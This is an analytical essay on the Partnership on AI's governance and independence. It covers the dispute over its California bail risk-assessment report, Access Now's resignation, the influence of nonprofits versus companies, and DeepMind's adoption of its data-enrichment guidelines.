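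In December 2024, the Partnership on AI (2024) announced a gift from Microsoft, in honour of Horvitz, to create a fund for the Council. PAI did not disclose the amount. The rule against earmarking covers only "primary" corporate funding, so the gift does not necessarily break it. But a founding company can still pay for a specific part of PAI's work, in this case a body meant to support PAI's independence.

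## Did equal seats prevent industry dominance?

Equal representation did not settle the argument about who controlled PAI. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, a member organisation, urged their director to leave PAI in December 2018, and Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. These critics knew PAI from the inside, unlike Cathy O'Neil, who had objected in 2016 to meetings she could not attend. They complained that companies had too much influence, but also that PAI would not take the positions they wanted. These complaints need separate answers, because PAI might have rejected those positions even without company influence.

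### The California bail statement

Rodrigo Ochigame made the Media Lab dispute public in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). He had worked for fourteen months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics under Joichi Ito, the lab's director, and stopped in August 2019, when Ito first apologised for his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The article is a participant's account and relies heavily on private messages. Neither Ito nor Suleyman responded to requests for comment.

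The dispute was about S.B. 10, a California law that replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessment. Risk assessment tools are statistical models that use facts such as age and criminal history to estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) explained that the law required every county to use such a tool to sort arrested people into low, medium and high risk. Ochigame calls S.B. 10 a bill, but it had already passed. The Judicial Council of California (2018) was asking for comments by 14 December on draft rules for how courts should use the scores.

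According to Ochigame, PAI staff asked academic members in November 2018 to contribute to a joint statement to the Council, writing that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected. Their research had led them to oppose the tools entirely, and they did not believe technical adjustments could make the tools fair. One colleague wrote that PAI's draft seemed to "validate" the tools by treating their faults as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another thought the ACLU and MIT were lending respectability to an effort they did not control: "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI."

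PAI staff responded to the criticism by acknowledging in the final version that many experts thought no court could justly detain someone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and argued that it was easy to make because none of the major companies in PAI sold pretrial tools. All five of the original founding companies, by contrast, were in the facial recognition market.

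### What PAI published

Ochigame quotes a sentence from the final version and uses a list of topics to show how technical Partnership on AI's (PAI's) approach was. Both the sentence and the list are almost identical to ones in PAI's press release of 26 April 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards*. The "final version" was therefore probably the report PAI published that day, or a text very close to it. If so, Ochigame left out the report's main recommendation, that policymakers should either not use the tools at all in decisions to incarcerate people or find ways to meet ten requirements.

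Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* was harsher about the tools than a reader of The Intercept would expect. It described its ten requirements for them as "largely unfulfilled". One requirement was that the data used to build a tool must measure what its makers want to predict. Courts want to know who will commit a serious crime, but the available data mostly record arrests. Police are much more likely to arrest Black Americans than white Americans for possessing marijuana, although the two groups use it at similar rates, so a model built on those arrests could exaggerate the risk from Black defendants. PAI knew of no tool whose makers had corrected for this kind of error and checked that the correction worked. It also wanted governments to reject tools with secret designs, and defendants to be able to challenge their scores.

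PAI raised some non-technical objections. It questioned whether a court may detain one person because of how others with similar records behaved, a question better data would not answer. It also advised legislatures to compare the tools with other possible reforms as well as with the existing bail system. These passages answer much of the Media Lab's criticism, at least as it applies to the published report.

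PAI still stopped short of the Media Lab researchers' position. Its members could not agree on whether a better tool might one day justify detention without a hearing, and PAI listed improving the tools as an alternative to giving them up. Peter Eckersley, who worked on the report at PAI, wrote on his website that the group agreed on what a system would need, but not on whether using one would ever be appropriate.

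People on both sides of the bail debate could accept that compromise. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a group that had argued for individual hearings in California, said in PAI's press release that, to Upturn's knowledge, no US jurisdiction was close to meeting the requirements. A few days later, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that described itself as a leader in studying and implementing pretrial risk assessments, also agreed with PAI's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). The Media Lab researchers had worried about this kind of outcome because supporters of the tools could treat PAI's objections as a list of things to fix.

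It is hard to tell whether companies softened the text. PAI said 30 to 40 Partners had suggested changes or written parts of it, but Alice Xiang, a PAI researcher, declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had contributed directly. VentureBeat reported that some members thought nobody could ever remove historical bias from the data, while others thought the tools could do better than biased judges. Arnold Ventures and others outside the technology industry also held the more favourable view, so a compromise on this point is not in itself evidence of company pressure.

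Members could also take positions independently. Human Rights Watch (2018) filed its own comment on the California rules, objecting that the law gave judges too much discretion and relied on profiling. EFF separately asked for meaningful restrictions. Both were PAI members by April 2019.

Lyons had told Congress in April 2018 that PAI did not lobby, and the dispute also tested that claim. Ochigame accepted that PAI's work might not meet the legal definition of lobbying but argued that PAI was trying to influence legislation. That seems right, since PAI's staff had said so in their request to members, and in the report they told legislators what to do. Lyons had also called PAI a resource for policymakers, which is compatible with giving such advice, and in this case the advice did not obviously serve the founders' commercial interests.

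### Ito, Suleyman and "whitewashing"

Ito shared some of his researchers' doubts. He complained in a private message, which Ochigame quotes, that people in PAI "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as those used for bail scores. The researchers urged him to leave PAI, and Ochigame wanted its academic and nonprofit members to form a rival alliance, but the Media Lab stayed.

In January 2019, Ochigame and colleagues joined a meeting between Ito and Suleyman, who was probably then on PAI's board. According to Ochigame, the two men discussed how the promotion of "AI ethics" had become a "whitewashing" effort, though they said their original intentions had been nobler. While planning the meeting, Ito had written that Suleyman meant PAI to be "much more substantive" when he was setting it up. Ito thought PAI was "just taking the trajectory that these things take".

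If this is accurate, one of PAI's two founding co-chairs privately accepted a large part of the case against the field he had helped to promote. But the evidence about Suleyman is weaker than the evidence about Ito, because Ochigame quotes Ito's messages and only paraphrases Suleyman. Suleyman's reported remarks were about AI ethics in general. The meeting also took place three months before PAI published its bail report, so neither man was judging the finished report.

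### Access Now's resignation

When Access Now joined PAI, about a year before it resigned, it wrote that ethical principles could only be a first step and that it would push for enforcement and accountability. PAI had no way to enforce anything, so some disappointment was likely.

In its resignation letter, Access Now told PAI's leaders that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" there. It had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that it could not reconcile PAI's publications with that position.

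The last point is a disagreement over policy. Access Now could have had the same trouble in an organisation where nonprofits held most of the votes, if that organisation sought consensus with companies that sold the technology. In an interview with VentureBeat, Lyons disputed Access Now's factual claim that companies had not changed. She said that PAI had been running programmes for only two years, that changing an industry takes time, and that some companies had already made "incremental choices" because of their involvement.

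Lyons's examples were weak. She mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that recognises AI-manipulated video. PAI helped oversee the contest, but it was Facebook's own project, so Facebook's participation is poor evidence that PAI changed the company's behaviour. Lyons also said PAI's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems internally, but she would not name the companies, and outsiders could not check her claim.

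PAI published an educational guide to facial recognition in 2020 but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Three of its members, the ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF, had led or supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers. Lyons said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact and was not always in the best position to take a stance.

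PAI had thus taken a firm position on bail tools, which its founders did not sell, but none on facial recognition, which they did. This fits the argument Ochigame had made ten months earlier. A more innocent explanation is that nearly all the experts PAI consulted agreed that existing bail tools were not ready for use in detaining people without a hearing, whereas its members were openly divided over banning facial recognition. But while an organisation waits for agreement, a company that already sells a product can keep selling it, and equal votes on a board do not remove that advantage.

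Lyons also confirmed that PAI had done no research on how AI helps technology companies concentrate power. A week earlier, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies, and all four had seats on PAI's board. PAI did have a project on sharing the wealth from AI more widely. No evidence has emerged that a company director blocked a study of monopoly, but the missing research is an obvious gap for an organisation concerned with AI's effects on society.

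### How much power did nonprofits have?

Nonprofits had some power in PAI. Carol Rose of the ACLU had the same vote on the board as any company director. Nonprofits made up more than half of PAI's members both in April 2019, when it had roughly 80, and in October 2020, when it had over 100. Lyons testified in 2018 that one company and one nonprofit Partner jointly chaired each working group. The group on fairness and transparency contributed heavily to the bail report. PAI also revised its text after the criticism from the Media Lab, which had no seat on the board.

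The timing of the researcher's claim helps explain it. Judging by PAI's tax return for 2018, nonprofits may not have held half the seats that December. Even with half the seats, nonprofit directors could not decide what went into a report, and nonprofits got no extra votes for being a majority of the Partners. They had to persuade PAI's staff, and PAI got much of its money from companies.

That dependence on company money is a common problem. Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* warns that civil society groups are unlikely to depart far from the interests of a company that pays for them to take part. Companies mostly pay PAI itself, so the pressure probably falls more on its staff than on the nonprofits.

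*Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) is one of the few academic studies based on interviews with PAI participants. Leibowicz spoke to 23 people about synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio that AI has generated or significantly altered. Thirteen came from organisations that had worked on PAI projects, and ten were policymakers. One civil society participant said PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought there was "just enough distance" between the two, because PAI would lose its identity if it did too much for industry.

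On this view, nonprofits get much of their influence from being able to leave, because PAI needs them for its credibility as a multistakeholder organisation and they pay no dues. However, a single resignation does PAI little harm, and Access Now's resignation did not lead PAI to support a ban. Leibowicz's evidence also has clear limits, which she discusses. She works for PAI and led both of the projects she studied. Of the thirteen participants, seven came from industry and only three from civil society, and people who had given up on PAI were unlikely to take part.

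### Evidence that a company changed

The best-documented case of a company changing its practice because of PAI came from DeepMind, two years after Access Now resigned. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer* (Jindal, 2022) describes how DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on data enrichment workers, who label images, clean data and check the output of AI systems. Many work in poor conditions, far from the companies that use their labor.

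PAI and a team at DeepMind turned the recommendations into a two-page set of guidelines, a new ethics review and several practical aids, including a spreadsheet of living wages in places where such workers commonly live. They tested these with two research teams before DeepMind introduced them across the organisation. According to PAI, a DeepMind team with a strong justification can ask for an exception to some of the guidelines, but never to paying a living wage or giving workers a way to contact the researchers. PAI reported that some researchers worried about the extra cost and time, so the new rules did place a real burden on the company.

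This is good evidence that PAI could change what a member company did, although it is PAI's own account. It is much weaker evidence that PAI could influence an unwilling company, because DeepMind had already noticed that its ethics process, designed for research volunteers, did not suit paid workers. It was looking for guidance and expected that guidance to lead to better data.

PAI has also persuaded companies to make public promises. Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok are among those that signed its guidelines on synthetic media, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which had given PAI $2.6 million since 2017. *Democratising AI* (2023), a scholarly paper, credits PAI with arranging initial non-binding agreements on generative AI, but cautions that people in participatory schemes usually select themselves, so their decisions have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy.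 Equal numbers on PAI's board do not solve this, because the public did not elect its members.

Leibowicz's interviewees disagreed about what such promises achieve. One person from industry thought voluntary guidance was an important first step towards agreement and could later inform legislation. Another, who had worked on voluntary commitments, said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind". Many interviewees thought voluntary guidance could help shape government rules but not replace them.

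### A self-regulator for AI

Ito made his remark about watering down in reply to David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, who had suggested a self-regulator for search and social media companies modelled on FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator. Ito doubted that industry groups represented civil society well. AFP reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body, also modelled on FINRA. Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Demis Hassabis, who proposed it, expects industry to provide most of the money. The head of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, has accused the leading US companies of forming a "cartel".
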